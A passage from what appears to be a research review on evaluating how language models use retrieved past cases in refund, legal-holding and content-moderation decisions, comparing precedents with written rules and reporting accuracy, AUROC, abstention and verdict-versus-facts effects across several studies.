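| Farthest fifth | 61 | 61 | 0 | 39 | 73 |
| All targets | 66 | 70 | +4 | 60 | 85 |

The repository appears to improve accuracy by four points, but the whole gain comes from the fifth of targets closest to a precedent, where accuracy rises by 20 points and copying does slightly better than the model. Across the other 400 targets, the gains and losses cancel out. If only 5% of real requests were that close to a precedent, the expected improvement would be one point (0.05 × 20) instead of four.

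The best-available figure of 73% in the farthest fifth is barely better than random retrieval if the three verdicts are equally common, because three precedents picked at random would then include the right verdict about 70% of the time (1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 0.70). Best-available figures are even less informative with only two possible verdicts, because any set of precedents with both verdicts includes the right one.

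### Targets to which no precedent applies

A retrieval program always returns cases, even when none is relevant to the request. The model should then decide as it would without the repository, so D, the distance between its verdicts with and without the precedents, should be close to zero. Superficially similar cases can still change its decisions. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026), four models broke a rule more often after correctly releasing a look-alike item than after releasing an exception to another rule. Four such precedents had little more effect than one.

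Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested whether models notice when the right precedent is missing, using CaseHOLD, a public test based on American court opinions. When judges cite an earlier case, they often add a short note of its holding, which is what the case decided. Each CaseHOLD item gives a passage with that note blanked out and five candidate holdings: the correct one and four with similar wording from different citations.

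Demir added a sixth option, that none of the listed holdings was right, to all 5,314 test items. In 1,670 randomly selected items, Demir also replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the sixth option became the right answer. A wrong pick means choosing any holding in one of these 1,670 items. A false abstention means choosing "none" in one of the other 3,644, where the correct holding was still listed.

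Six of the ten models were ordinary language models that generate text. The other four were decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of text. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Type | Accuracy, original test | Accuracy, with "none" option | Wrong picks | False abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | decision | 78.3 | 63.9 | 30.1 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | generative | 88.2 | 78.4 | 37.8 | 4.2 |
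| d1-ultra | decision | 84.9 | 73.6 | 41.0 | 9.5 |
| pplx-decider v1.2 | decision | 88.1 | 73.1 | 56.5 | 1.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | decision | 72.2 | 58.2 | 60.8 | 9.5 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | generative | 74.6 | 60.8 | 61.6 | 7.0 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | generative | 70.9 | 57.0 | 65.1 | 7.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | generative | 77.6 | 62.1 | 67.1 | 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | generative | 75.2 | 56.5 | 81.1 | 2.6 |
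| GPT-4o-mini | generative | 67.4 | 50.1 | 85.6 | 2.1 |

Most of the models usually chose a holding when none was right. Accuracy alone does not show how widely they differed in this. On the test with the extra option, d1-ultra and pplx-decider are within a point of each other in accuracy, but pplx-decider made far more wrong picks. The wrong-pick rate can also mislead on its own. Qwen3-8B, a small model, made wrong picks only 21.8% of the time before any training on the task, but it also rejected the correct holding 58.1% of the time, because it was more ready to answer "none". This readiness is the model's operating point, which is separate from its ability to distinguish items that have a correct holding from items that don't. Users can adjust a decision model's operating point by changing how high the probability of "none" must be before the model abstains.

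Demir also tried accepting Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider agreed. This cut wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4% of all items, but raised the share of items sent to a person unnecessarily from 3.0% to 12.7%.

CaseHOLD tests whether a model can match a holding to a passage, which is only one step in deciding a new case. Its list of options also mentions that none may apply, whereas a prompt with retrieved precedents often does not. An evaluator can adapt the design by deleting every applicable precedent for some targets, so that the program retrieves the next closest cases. Ideally, the evaluator runs each target both with and without its applicable precedents, as *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) does with science questions by listing the correct answer in one version and omitting it from the other. Any difference in results then comes from the missing answer, not the choice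 of questions.

### Cases the model already knows

A target can be new to the repository but not to the model. Contamination means that test material was in the model's training data. *WinoWhat* (2025) describes degrees of contamination, from general information about a test to the test items and their answers. In a legal example from *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), a model was supposed to forecast the outcome of an American appeal using only information from before the ruling, but it stated the ruling's date and result and gave a probability of 0, which was correct. With later information blocked, its estimate was 0.15. Such recall was less common in legal forecasts than in the study's other subjects.

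Contamination usually makes a repository look less useful than it is. Suppose a model remembers the right verdict for 40% of the targets, and the repository improves the model's accuracy by ten points on the rest. The measured gain is only six points, because the model would have gotten the remembered cases right without the repository.

Few companies publish their training data, so evaluators look for indirect evidence that a model was trained on the test cases. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (Arvin, 2025) replaced the case names and citations in CaseHOLD with invented ones, and GPT-4o's score fell only from 0.744 to 0.728. Demir repeated this on 406 items, and scores fell by 0.5 to 5.7 percentage points, depending on the model. But when Demir gave the models only the citation, without the passage, Gemini chose the right holding 74.4% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The models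 had information about many of the cases, although they rarely needed it to answer when they had the passage. These tests cannot show whether a model was trained on the passages themselves.

Another check is to test models on decisions made after their training ended, which they cannot have memorised. Ovcharov found that all nine models were 0.3 to 3.0 points less accurate on court decisions from 2025 onwards than on those up to 2023. Two of the models had finished training before 2025, but their losses of 2.1 and 2.4 points were no larger than those of several newer models, so the decline probably reflects changes in the decisions themselves.

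Rewriting public cases can make them less recognisable, but it may also change the right verdict. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) describes a test question about whether it was wrong to leave an iron on in a hotel room or to abandon one's family. An automatic rewrite turned it into a question about the philosophical definition of wrongness, with an incorrect answer key. People should therefore judge each case again after it is rewritten.

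The safest option is to write new cases under new policies. Yao and colleagues did this for three fictional shops and three fictional insurers, each with four or five rules. No model could have seen these policies, but DeepSeek, one of the models tested, drafted many of the requests and all of the precedents, and its decisions served as the reference verdicts for those precedents. Yao and colleagues also paraphrased public policies such as Steam's. The models may have known the originals, but a person wrote every case and judged every precedent, so the reference verdicts did not depend on a tested model. Three other people checked a sample.

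## Do past cases produce fewer errors than principles alone?

To count errors, an evaluator needs many targets with a recorded right answer. Content moderation has many because online platforms keep records of what their moderators remove. Three research teams have compared cases with principles on moderation decisions, and the results for cases range from a gain of 33 percentage points to a small loss.

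Chen and Zhang gave the decision-maker either written rules or past cases. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) made much the same comparison with posts from the social network Bluesky. Both studies test which kind of guidance works better on its own. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) instead added cases to a prompt that already contained the rules, which comes closest to measuring what a repository adds to principles alone.

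### Cases in place of community rules

Chen and Zhang used two tasks. In one, the decision-maker had to keep or remove comments from the Reddit communities r/Games, r/Coronavirus and r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a personal conflict. The reference verdict was what the moderators had done. In the other task, the decision-maker rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5, as one of two groups of people would. Both groups had often seen toxic posts, but only one had been a target of them. The reference verdict was the group's average rating, rounded to a whole number.

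In the rules condition, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo received the community's published guidelines, or a list of signs of toxicity, and gave its decision. In the case condition, it received no rules. A program retrieved the 15 past cases most similar to the new comment, and the model judged separately whether each one was relevant. The program then adopted the most common verdict among the relevant cases. If there was a tie, or if the model found no case relevant, the program used the verdict from the most similar case.

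Precedents used this way are binding, meaning that the ones selected determine the verdict. GPT-4 Turbo selected the precedents but never gave its own verdict.

Chen and Zhang also ran the comparison with 35 Reddit users and 60 paid online workers. Participants in the case condition marked which of the 15 cases were precedents and then gave their own decision, which could differ from those precedents. Each of them therefore produced two verdicts on a comment, one that treated the precedents as binding and one that did not. The table gives the change in accuracy compared with the rules condition, in percentage points.

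| Group | Model, binding | People, binding | People, non-binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, seen but not targeted | +23.6 | +16.7 | not significant |
| Toxicity, seen and targeted | +20.8 | +19.1 | not significant |
| r/Coronavirus | +23.9 | +23.3 | not significant |
| r/Games | +32.9 | +16.0 | not significant |
| r/AmItheAsshole | +10.6 (not significant) | +3.3 (not significant) | +20.0 |

In four of the five groups, both people and the model made fewer errors with binding precedents than with rules. In those four groups, people who saw the same cases but decided freely did not do significantly better than people with rules. This may be because they relied on their own opinions, which matched the moderators less well than the past decisions did.

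The evidence for binding is weaker than it appears in the table. Chen and Zhang compared each kind of precedent with the rules, and a significant result for only one kind doesn't establish that the two kinds differ. In r/AmItheAsshole the pattern was reversed, with free decisions beating the rules by 20 points. The human samples were also small. Each participant judged ten comments, and the r/Coronavirus result rests on a single set of ten. The researchers did not test non-binding precedents with the model, because they could not fit all the cases into one prompt.

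Chen and Zhang suggest that r/AmItheAsshole differed because its moderators are lenient and usually leave doubtful comments up. Cases help most where a rule is ambiguous, so a community that tolerates ambiguity may gain less from them.

For the Reddit comments, moderators of the same community made both the decisions used as precedents and those used as reference verdicts. The cases would therefore reflect any habits the moderators never wrote into their guidelines. That is a good reason to keep a repository, but it also means the gain is greater agreement with those moderators, whether or not they applied their own rules well.

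### How many cases to retrieve

Chen and Zhang also estimated what would have happened with fewer cases. They took the precedents that people and the model had selected from the 15 and kept only those among the closest one, three, five or ten.

Accuracy did not rise consistently with the number of cases, and it did not differ significantly between neighbouring case counts. For r/Coronavirus and for people who had seen toxic posts without being targets, accuracy levelled off at about three to five cases, while for r/Games it was still improving at ten. Results were erratic with one or three cases, probably because a single relevant precedent could easily fall just outside the limit.

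These results support avoiding very small retrieval windows, but not the broader claim in the paper's abstract that larger windows are beneficial. An evaluator needs reference verdicts to find the number of retrieved cases at which accuracy levels off. A refund desk has no such verdicts for new requests, so it would be safer to retrieve somewhat more cases than it seems to need.

### A detailed policy against examples

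Majumdar and colleagues gave models much more policy text. They collected four sets of 1,000 Bluesky posts: a random sample, posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled as harmful, unlabelled posts that resembled those the service had labelled, and posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and charities, which were expected to be harmless. To produce the reference verdicts, two of the researchers judged every post against Bluesky's definitions, and a third settled their disagreements.

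The full policy was 3,014 words long and included a definition of each type of harm, Bluesky's community guidelines, and detailed rules about what each label covers. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators follow, so the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet write detailed points from the documentation of Hive, a commercial image classifier that Bluesky uses.

In the example condition, models saw the definitions, ten past posts for each of nine types of harm, and ten safe posts. Bluesky's moderation service had labeled the harmful posts. The researchers selected examples either at random, by closeness to the new post ("contextual"), or by closeness to the average post with that label ("prototypical"). Prototypical examples worked best.

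The main score was F1, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are really harmful, and recall is the share of harmful posts that the model flags. F1 is their harmonic mean,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and it is high only when both are high. The next table gives results on the random sample, with the full policy before the arrow and prototypical examples after it.

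| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.55 → 0.53 | 0.67 → 0.67 | 0.60 → 0.59 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.31 → 0.27 | 0.58 → 0.88 | 0.41 → 0.42 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 → 0.31 | 0.67 → 0.92 | 0.52 → 0.47 |

Bluesky's own service scored 0.22 on the same posts. Google's Gemma 4 was the only open-weight model that handled examples well. Others, such as Alibaba's Qwen models, did worse with examples than with the full policy.

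The difference between 0.60 and 0.59 is almost certainly noise, because only about 25 of the 1,000 random posts were harmful. Gemini's figures are consistent with 16 correct flags out of 24 harmful posts in both conditions, with 13 false alarms under the policy and 14 with examples, so the gap is one false alarm. The set of posts resembling moderated ones is more informative, because about 35% of them were harmful. On that set, F1 went from 0.83 under the policy to 0.84 with examples for Gemini, from 0.81 to 0.82 for Gemma, and from 0.79 to 0.76 for GPT-5.6.

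Using the most similar posts as examples increased false alarms. Across ten models, the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged in the random sample was 13.6% with prototypical examples, 17.2% with random examples and 28.7% with these contextual examples. Much of the increase came from the label "rude", where false alarms rose from 523 to 1,247. With contextual examples, Meta's Llama 4 flagged 30.9% of the posts from verified organisations, although annotators had found nothing harmful in those posts. Gemini's results varied much less, and it never flagged more than 6% of the random sample.

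Examples were also expensive. Running Gemini on all 4,000 posts cost $40.68 with the full policy, $112.77 with prototypical examples and $493.87 with contextual ones. For GPT-5.6, prototypical examples raised the cost from $62.65 to $2,000.78. Many examples contain images, which take far more processing than a few thousand words. Contextual examples also change with every post, so the system can't process them once and reuse the result. Automatic filters blocked 11.4% of the moderated posts when Gemini's prompts contained examples, compared with at most 0.7% when the prompts contained policy text.

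Models mostly agreed with each other, whether they were given prototypical examples or the full policy. On the moderated posts, Gemma and Gemini scored 0.82 on Gwet's AC1 (agreement corrected for chance) with the examples. Gemma and Qwen 3.5 scored 0.78 with the full policy. These scores come from different pairs of models, so they are not evidence that examples increase agreement.

Gemma also gave 82.4% of the moderated posts the same label with the policy and with examples. It labeled 27 of the moderated posts "safe" with the policy but "harmful" with examples, and the annotators agreed with the "safe" label on 22 of them. Many of the disputed posts contained mild profanity or political argument, which the detailed rules explicitly allow.

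Majumdar and colleagues found evidence that, for the best models, about 100 examples can work roughly as well as 2,800 words of guidelines and rules. They never put the full policy and the examples in the same prompt, so their results don't show whether those models would have made fewer errors with both.

### Adding cases while the rules stay fixed

Mazzoni and Failla tested two decision models, Jev and Laya, which return probabilities instead of text. In the rules condition, the model received the rules and chose the one that a comment broke, or "no rules broken". The other condition kept the same rules and possible answers and added only the five most similar past cases with their verdicts.

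Mazzoni and Failla used two collections, PluRule and HateModerate. PluRule contains pairs of comments from the same Reddit discussion, where one comment broke a named community rule and the other is treated as compliant. On PluRule, they tested the six largest communities separately, and then the published test set, which covers many more communities. HateModerate contains sentences matched to 41 parts of Facebook's hate-speech policy. In both collections, the precedents' verdicts came from the same source as the reference verdicts.

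Their main score was exact-match accuracy, which counts an answer as correct only if the model picks the right rule or rightly answers that no rule was broken. The first two figures in each row are percentages, and the gains are in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

| Test | Model | Rules only | Rules and cases | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PluRule, six largest communities | Jev | 52.7 | 65.1 | +12.35 (11.62 to 13.09) |
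| PluRule, six largest communities | Laya | 38.1 | 36.7 | −1.4 (−2.1 to −0.7) |
| PluRule, test set | Jev | 48.4 | 53.6 | +5.20 (4.42 to 5.99) |
| PluRule, test set | Laya | 35.8 | 37.1 | +1.4 (0.5 to 2.2) |
| HateModerate | Jev | 29.4 | 51.6 | +22.20 (20.56 to 23.83) |
| HateModerate | Laya | 6.2 | 15.5 | +9.3 |

Jev did better on all three tests when given cases, mostly because it named the right rule more often. With cases, it identified the exact rule for 62.3% of violations in the six large communities, up from 37.1% without them. The share of compliant comments it cleared there hardly changed.

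These scores are still low. Half the PluRule comments are compliant, so a program that always answers "no rules broken" scores 50%. On the test set, Jev scored below 50% with rules alone and less than four points above it with cases.

The gain was probably smaller on the test set because suitable precedents were scarcer. For comments that broke a rule about post titles, the five retrieved cases included a violation of the same rule only 14.8% of the time, compared with 51.6% for civility rules.

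In the six-community test, precedents could be any comments from the target's community except those in its discussion pair. Mazzoni and Failla therefore repeated the test with precedents from the training data only. Jev's accuracy rose from 56.1% to 67.5% on one set of held-out comments and from 55.2% to 68.1% on another, so the gain did not depend on using precedents from outside the training data. These runs used longer prompts than the main runs, which used prompts shortened to fit Laya as well. With the longer prompts, Jev's gains on the three main tests were slightly smaller, at 11.7, 4.4 and 16.9 points.

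Keeping the list of answers fixed mattered a lot. In another condition, Jev had rules and cases but could choose only "no rules broken" or a rule that appeared in the retrieved violations. Its accuracy on the PluRule test set rose from 53.6% to 58.2%, but the share of violations for which it named the right rule fell from 43.9% to 28.7%. With fewer rules to choose from, it answered "no rules broken" more often, which raised its accuracy because that answer is correct for half of the test set.

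### Better discrimination or a shifted operating point

Precedents can reduce a model's errors in two ways. They can improve discrimination, which is the model's ability to tell harmful posts from harmless ones. Or they can shift its operating point, so that it flags posts more or less readily without telling them apart any better.

Suppose a model scores posts for harm from 0 to 1, and a program flags every post above 0.5. Two harmless posts score 0.10 and 0.30, and two harmful ones score 0.40 and 0.60. The program misses one harmful post, so its accuracy is 75%. If adding precedents raises every score by 0.15, the program flags only the two harmful posts, and accuracy reaches 100%. But the posts are in the same order as before, and lowering the threshold to 0.35 without a repository would have had the same effect.

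AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well scores separate harmful posts from harmless ones, independent of the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful post gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the example, AUROC is 1 both before and after the precedents are added.

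Mazzoni and Failla calculated AUROC on three collections for which the model had to decide whether a post was offensive or unsafe. OLID contains tweets, HateXplain contains social media posts, and the third is a text version of the Bluesky posts, with captions in place of images. Each entry shows the AUROC without precedents and then with five.

| Collection | Model | AUROC | Accuracy (%) | F1 (%) |
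|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLID | Jev | 0.789 → 0.816 | 69.7 → 74.0 | 62.3 → 64.6 |
| OLID | Laya | 0.800 → 0.702 | 74.5 → 52.9 | 62.0 → 56.1 |
| HateXplain | Jev | 0.749 → 0.755 | 56.3 → 63.3 | 64.5 → 66.3 |
| HateXplain | Laya | 0.604 → 0.515 | 56.1 → 43.3 | 57.3 → 59.3 |
| Bluesky posts | Jev | 0.902 → 0.940 | 84.4 → 87.4 | 71.8 → 79.6 |
| Bluesky posts | Laya | 0.658 → 0.723 | 62.2 → 50.5 | 46.7 → 53.8 |

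With precedents, Jev's accuracy on HateXplain rose by seven points, but its AUROC barely changed. Jev labeled 81.1% of the posts offensive without precedents and 67.0% with them, when only about 42% were offensive. Most of the accuracy gain probably came from labeling fewer posts offensive. On the Bluesky posts, its AUROC clearly improved as well.

Laya's results on HateXplain show that F1 can mislead. With precedents, its F1 rose by two points, but its ability to tell offensive posts from others fell almost to the level of guessing, and it called 97.4% of posts offensive. A program that called every post offensive would have an F1 of about 59% on this collection, practically the same as Laya's. On the Bluesky posts, by contrast, Laya ranked posts better with precedents but flagged so many that its accuracy fell by almost 12 points. A different threshold might have turned that better ranking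 into fewer errors.

None of these three tests included a written policy, so their AUROC figures compare having precedents with having no guidance. In the six PluRule communities, where the models had the rules both with and without cases, Jev flagged 74.4% of violations with cases and 60.4% without. It cleared 67.8% of compliant comments with cases and 68.3% without. The cases therefore improved Jev's discrimination even though it already had the rules, because if it had only started flagging more comments overall, it would have wrongly flagged many more compliant ones. Laya flagged slightly more violations with cases (29.4%, up from 25.2%) but cleared fewer compliant comments (67.9%, down from 74.5%).

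GPT-5.6 and Gemma also flagged more posts, both harmful and harmless, when Majumdar and colleagues gave them examples. Gemma found about six more harmful posts in the random sample and wrongly flagged about 26 more harmless ones. Whether that is better depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, which F1 doesn't measure.

A similar problem arises when a model may decline to decide. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) reports an experiment on models that compare candidate answers. Using examples instead of paraphrases cut wrong choices from 20.5% to 17.0% of all items, but it also cut correct choices from 50.0% to 43.7%. With examples, the system decided fewer items, and its accuracy on those it did decide was almost unchanged, at 72.0% compared with 71.0% for paraphrases. An evaluator who counted only wrong choices would have mistaken an effect that came almost entirely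 from abstaining for an improvement.

### Why the results differ

The model clearly matters, because Jev and Laya received identical prompts in the main comparisons, yet the precedents that helped Jev often helped Laya little or made it perform worse. The other explanations are conjectures, because the three studies differ in many ways and no experiment has varied these features one at a time.

The amount of detail in the rules may explain why cases did so well on Reddit but no better than the policy on Bluesky. Chen and Zhang used published guidelines, which often omit norms that a community's regular members take for granted. Majumdar and colleagues supplied detailed rules and exceptions, and found that adding this detail to bare definitions raised F1 by up to 25% and roughly halved the share of posts flagged. Examples also improved on the bare definitions for the best models. Perhaps cases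 and detailed rules supply much of the same missing information, so whichever is added second helps less.

Research on text annotation offers some support for this. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that language models depend more directly on written instructions than human annotators do, because people also draw on training and discussion. In two applications, revising unclear instructions reduced the errors the revisions targeted. But Jev gained most on HateModerate, where it already had descriptions of all 41 policies, so detailed rules can't be the whole explanation. To test this properly, an evaluator would need to compare short and detailed versions of the same rules, each with and without cases.

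The choice of examples probably explains a sharper contradiction between two studies of Bluesky posts. Similar examples caused many false alarms for Majumdar and colleagues but helped both of Mazzoni and Failla's models rank posts. The two teams defined "similar" differently. Mazzoni and Failla retrieved the five closest posts whatever their verdict, so a harmless post would often have harmless neighbours. Majumdar and colleagues retrieved the ten closest posts for every type of harm, so even a harmless joke was accompanied by 90 posts marked as violations and only ten safe posts. The safe posts all came from organisations, and an ordinary user's joke may have looked more like the rude examples than like a charity's announcement.

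Models with publicly available weights had a further disadvantage in the example condition. The prompts were too long for them, so the researchers split the decision into three, covering sexual, graphic and hostile content. They counted a post as harmful if any of the three answers flagged it, which will usually produce more false alarms than a single decision.

The gain Mazzoni and Failla report on the Bluesky posts may also be partly an artefact. They combined all four sets and drew precedents from the same pool as the targets. The share of harmful posts ranged from none in the set from organisations to 83.7% in the moderated set. A post's closest precedents could therefore reveal which set it came from, and a model could use that to guess whether the post was harmful.

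The precedents' verdicts also differed in quality. The annotators judged 16.3% of the posts in the moderated set to be safe, although Bluesky's service had labelled them all as harmful. If the examples in the prompts had a similar error rate, about one "violation" in six showed the model a verdict that would be marked wrong in the test. Chen and Zhang avoided this mismatch, as did Mazzoni and Failla. The mismatch is one of several confounds that can make cases look better or worse than they are.

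Chen and Zhang may have found large gains partly because their procedure was the only one that prevented the model from overruling the precedents it had selected. Their procedure also combined up to 15 separate judgements into a vote, while the rules condition relied on one judgement. Models can now read far longer prompts than GPT-4 Turbo could, so an evaluator could run the missing test by giving a model all 15 cases at once, letting it decide freely, and comparing its verdicts with a vote among the cases it marks as relevant.

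### Outside moderation

Moderation is unusual because the texts are short, there are huge numbers of past decisions, and the rules depend heavily on local custom. A refund desk has a written policy with definite limits, so past cases may matter mainly where the policy leaves room for discretion.

*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) covers refunds, warranties and insurance claims, and finds that the verdicts and facts of precedents influence close decisions in opposite directions. If these effects partly cancel out, error rates with and without cases could be nearly equal even though the model responds strongly to the cases.

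*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) points out a related limit of error rates in text annotation: a model can agree with human verdicts without following the rules it was given. The paper therefore changes the definitions and the example verdicts independently, while keeping the retrieved texts the same. The same design would suit a refund desk because it can distinguish a model that follows the written policy from one that copies the examples, even when both give the right answer on ordinary requests.

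## Does a model follow the verdicts of past cases or their facts?

A past case could influence a refund decision through its verdict or through its facts. A model might approve a request because customers with the same complaint got their money back, or deny it because those customers had a stronger claim. An evaluator can separate the two influences by changing only the past cases' verdicts, or only their facts, while keeping the new request and the written rules fixed. Yao and colleagues did this with the Steam request and 64 others.

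### Changing one part at a time

The requests fell under nine public policies, including Steam's refund rules, Apple's warranty and the US tax authority's rules for waiving penalties. One person wrote 310 requests meant as close calls, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided each of them four times without precedents. The targets were the 65 borderline requests that it approved one, two or three times out of four.

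The same person then wrote six close variants of each target by changing one to five facts. Under the policy, three variants deserved approval and three deserved denial. In the Steam target, the customer had played for three hours. The approvable variants changed only the playing time, to between 40 minutes and an hour and a half, which is within the two-hour limit. The deniable variants were the ones with the in-game currency, the cheating ban and the 200-day-old purchase.

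Six versions of the prompt contained precedents, either the three approvable variants or the three deniable ones. Each set appeared with three approvals, with three denials and with no verdicts. A seventh version had no precedents. DeepSeek decided every target six times in each version, for a total of 390 decisions per version.

Let P(f, v) be the approval rate on the targets when the precedents have facts f and recorded verdicts v. The verdict effect is

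V = ½ [P(approvable, approve) − P(approvable, deny) + P(deniable, approve) − P(deniable, deny)],

which is the change in approval when only the verdicts switch from denial to approval, averaged over the two sets of facts. The facts contrast is

F = P(approvable, none) − P(deniable, none),

the change when precedents without verdicts have approvable facts instead of deniable ones. A model that treated a request like the cases beside it would have a positive value for both.

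### Verdicts and facts work in opposite directions

The table shows how often DeepSeek approved the targets, in per cent. Without precedents, it approved 55.1%.

| Recorded verdicts | Deniable facts | Approvable facts |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | 28.7 | 5.6 |
| None | 59.2 | 33.1 |
| Approve | 73.6 | 44.1 |

Switching the past cases' verdicts from denial to approval raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 38.5 points when the cases had approvable facts and by 44.9 points when they had deniable ones. V is the average of the two, 41.7 points. The facts contrast is −26.2 points (calculated before rounding). In all three rows of the table, DeepSeek approved fewer requests when the past cases had approvable facts than when they had deniable ones.

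Denials had more influence than approvals. Compared with the same facts without verdicts, adding denials lowered the approval rate by 27.5 and 30.5 points, while adding approvals raised it by only 11.0 and 14.4. It didn't matter much whether the verdicts were right. Wrong denials shifted DeepSeek's decisions nearly as much as correct ones, and wrong approvals shifted them slightly more than correct ones.

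Yao and colleagues repeated the public-policy experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. They also measured the verdict effect in three models on 34 requests under the six fictional policies. The next table gives the effects in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict effect, public policies | +41.7 (31.3 to 52.0) | +32.7 (22.2 to 41.9) | not tested |
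| Verdict effect, fictional policies | +53.7 (40.7 to 66.7) | +31.2 (18.4 to 44.6) | +30.9 (16.9 to 45.7) |
| Facts contrast, public policies | −26.2 (−40.0 to −12.8) | −21.0 (−35.4 to −9.5) | not tested |

The direction of both effects is well supported. For DeepSeek, the verdict effect was positive and the facts contrast was negative in all nine public policies. The sizes of the effects are less certain, and they apply to requests chosen because DeepSeek's decisions on them were inconsistent.

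The format of the prompt made little difference. On the fictional policies, the verdict effect was between 40.8 and 46.3 points whether the precedents appeared in a user's message, in the model's own earlier message or as the result of a database search. Letting DeepSeek reason before answering reduced the effect from 55.1 to 37.5 points. But reasoning also lowered DeepSeek's approval rate when it saw no precedents, from 54.4% to 25.0%, so the smaller effect may not mean that it relied less on past verdicts.

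A model might also confuse a precedent with the request and decide the precedent instead. The researchers checked whether the model's stated reasons mentioned facts that appeared only in the precedents. They found such facts in 48 of DeepSeek's 2,340 decisions with precedents, and excluding those decisions did not change their conclusions.

### Why correct precedents appear to do little

In a well-kept repository, the verdicts match the facts. Only two cells of the approval table describe that situation: approvals on approvable facts (44.1%) and denials on deniable facts (28.7%). These approval rates differ by 15.4 points, although changing the verdicts alone changes the rate by 41.7 points.

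The difference between those two cells is the verdict effect plus the average facts contrast in the rows with verdicts. That contrast is −29.5 points in the "approve" row and −23.1 in the "deny" row, which average to −26.3. Adding this to the verdict effect of 41.7 points gives a difference of 15.4. When every verdict is wrong, the two effects reinforce each other instead of partly offsetting each other. Approvals on deniable facts led to 73.6% approval and denials on approvable facts to 5.6%, a difference of 68.0 points.

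An evaluator who tested only correct precedents would therefore underestimate how strongly the model responds to verdicts. Comparing correct precedents only with no precedents could be even more misleading. DeepSeek's approval rate was 55.1% with no precedents, 33.1% with the facts of three past cases but no verdicts, and 44.1% when those cases were correctly marked as approved. The facts lowered the rate by 22 points and the verdicts raised it by 11, so comparing only the first and last rates could wrongly suggest that seeing approvals made the model less likely to approve.

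### Is the reaction to the facts a mistake?

The facts contrast comes mostly from the approvable cases. A second experiment used the same 65 targets, with a database search that returned no cases as the baseline, to keep the prompts as similar as possible. Adding approvable variants without verdicts lowered approval by 22.3 points (95% interval 12.9 to 32.2). Adding deniable variants, also without verdicts, raised it by 6.7 points (95% interval −2.2 to 15.2), which may be due to chance.

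Some of this may be good reasoning, since the policy has a two-hour limit and three hours of play look worse beside three customers who all stayed under it. If the approvable cases were drawing attention to a real defect, they should lower approval mainly on requests that deserve denial. To check this, Yao and colleagues had three people judge 40 of the targets from the written policy alone. They agreed to approve 19 and deny 20, and found too little information to decide one. The facts contrast was −24.6 points on the requests they would approve and −23.3 on those they would deny.

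On requests that people would approve, the facts of approvable precedents moved DeepSeek away from the human answer. But the two groups are small, and the interval for the difference between them runs from −25.2 to 23.5 points, so the reaction could still be considerably stronger in one group than in the other.

Yao and colleagues offer two explanations. In the first, which they call discriminative inference, the model compares the target request with the approvable cases to find what the request lacks, and counts this against it even where the rules don't make it decisive. In the second, a contrast bias, strong cases raise the standard for approval, as a good essay can make the next one look worse.

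Precedents that are approvable under a rule unrelated to the target would distinguish between these explanations. They would not point to anything missing from the target, so they would lower approval only if the model had a contrast bias. The experiments included almost no precedents of this kind. Even when the precedents were variants of another request, the approvable ones relied on entirely different rules for only four of the 65 targets.

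The result model explains part of the pattern. Under it, the correct precedents for the Steam request don't force a decision, because approving a customer who played for 90 minutes does not commit the shop to approving one who played for three hours, and denying a customer with a cheating ban does not commit it to denying one without. The wrong verdicts do force a decision. If the shop refunded a game after 200 days and 120 hours, it has to refund this one, and if it refused a customer who was within both limits, it has to refuse this one. A judge who reasoned this way would react most strongly to the mislabelled sets, as DeepSeek did across all the targets. But the result model needs verdicts, so it can't explain why the facts alone had much the same effect.

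Earlier requests in a conversation may have a similar influence. In another test, DeepSeek decided three clear-cut cases and then a borderline one in the same conversation. It approved the borderline request 9.4 points less often after three approvals than after three denials, but the interval (−26.8 to 5.4) includes zero.

### Precedents from another request

The precedents so far were near-copies of the target, and a repository will rarely contain near-copies of a new situation. Yao and colleagues therefore tested each target with related cases, using the close variants of another randomly chosen target under the same policy. The effects are again in percentage points, and all come from the same set of DeepSeek runs.

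| | Target's own variants | Another request's variants |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict effect | +42.7 (31.5 to 53.4) | +9.0 (0.0 to 16.5) |
| Facts contrast | −29.0 (−42.8 to −15.2) | −22.3 (−34.8 to −9.3) |

The verdict effect fell by almost four-fifths. The facts contrast fell by less than a quarter, which could be chance. DeepSeek seems to have treated a verdict on a different problem as weak evidence about this one, but the facts of that problem still affected its decision.

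With the verdict effect this small, correct precedents may move decisions the wrong way. The paper reports a facts contrast of −18.4 points, averaged over all three rows, with another request's variants. Combined with the unlabelled figure, this gives an average of about −16.5 for the two rows with verdicts. Adding the verdict effect of 9.0 gives −7.5, so three correct approvals would have led to fewer approvals than three correct denials. This estimate has no interval and could be chance, but a simple comparison of approving and denying precedents could come out negative even though the model follows verdicts to some degree.

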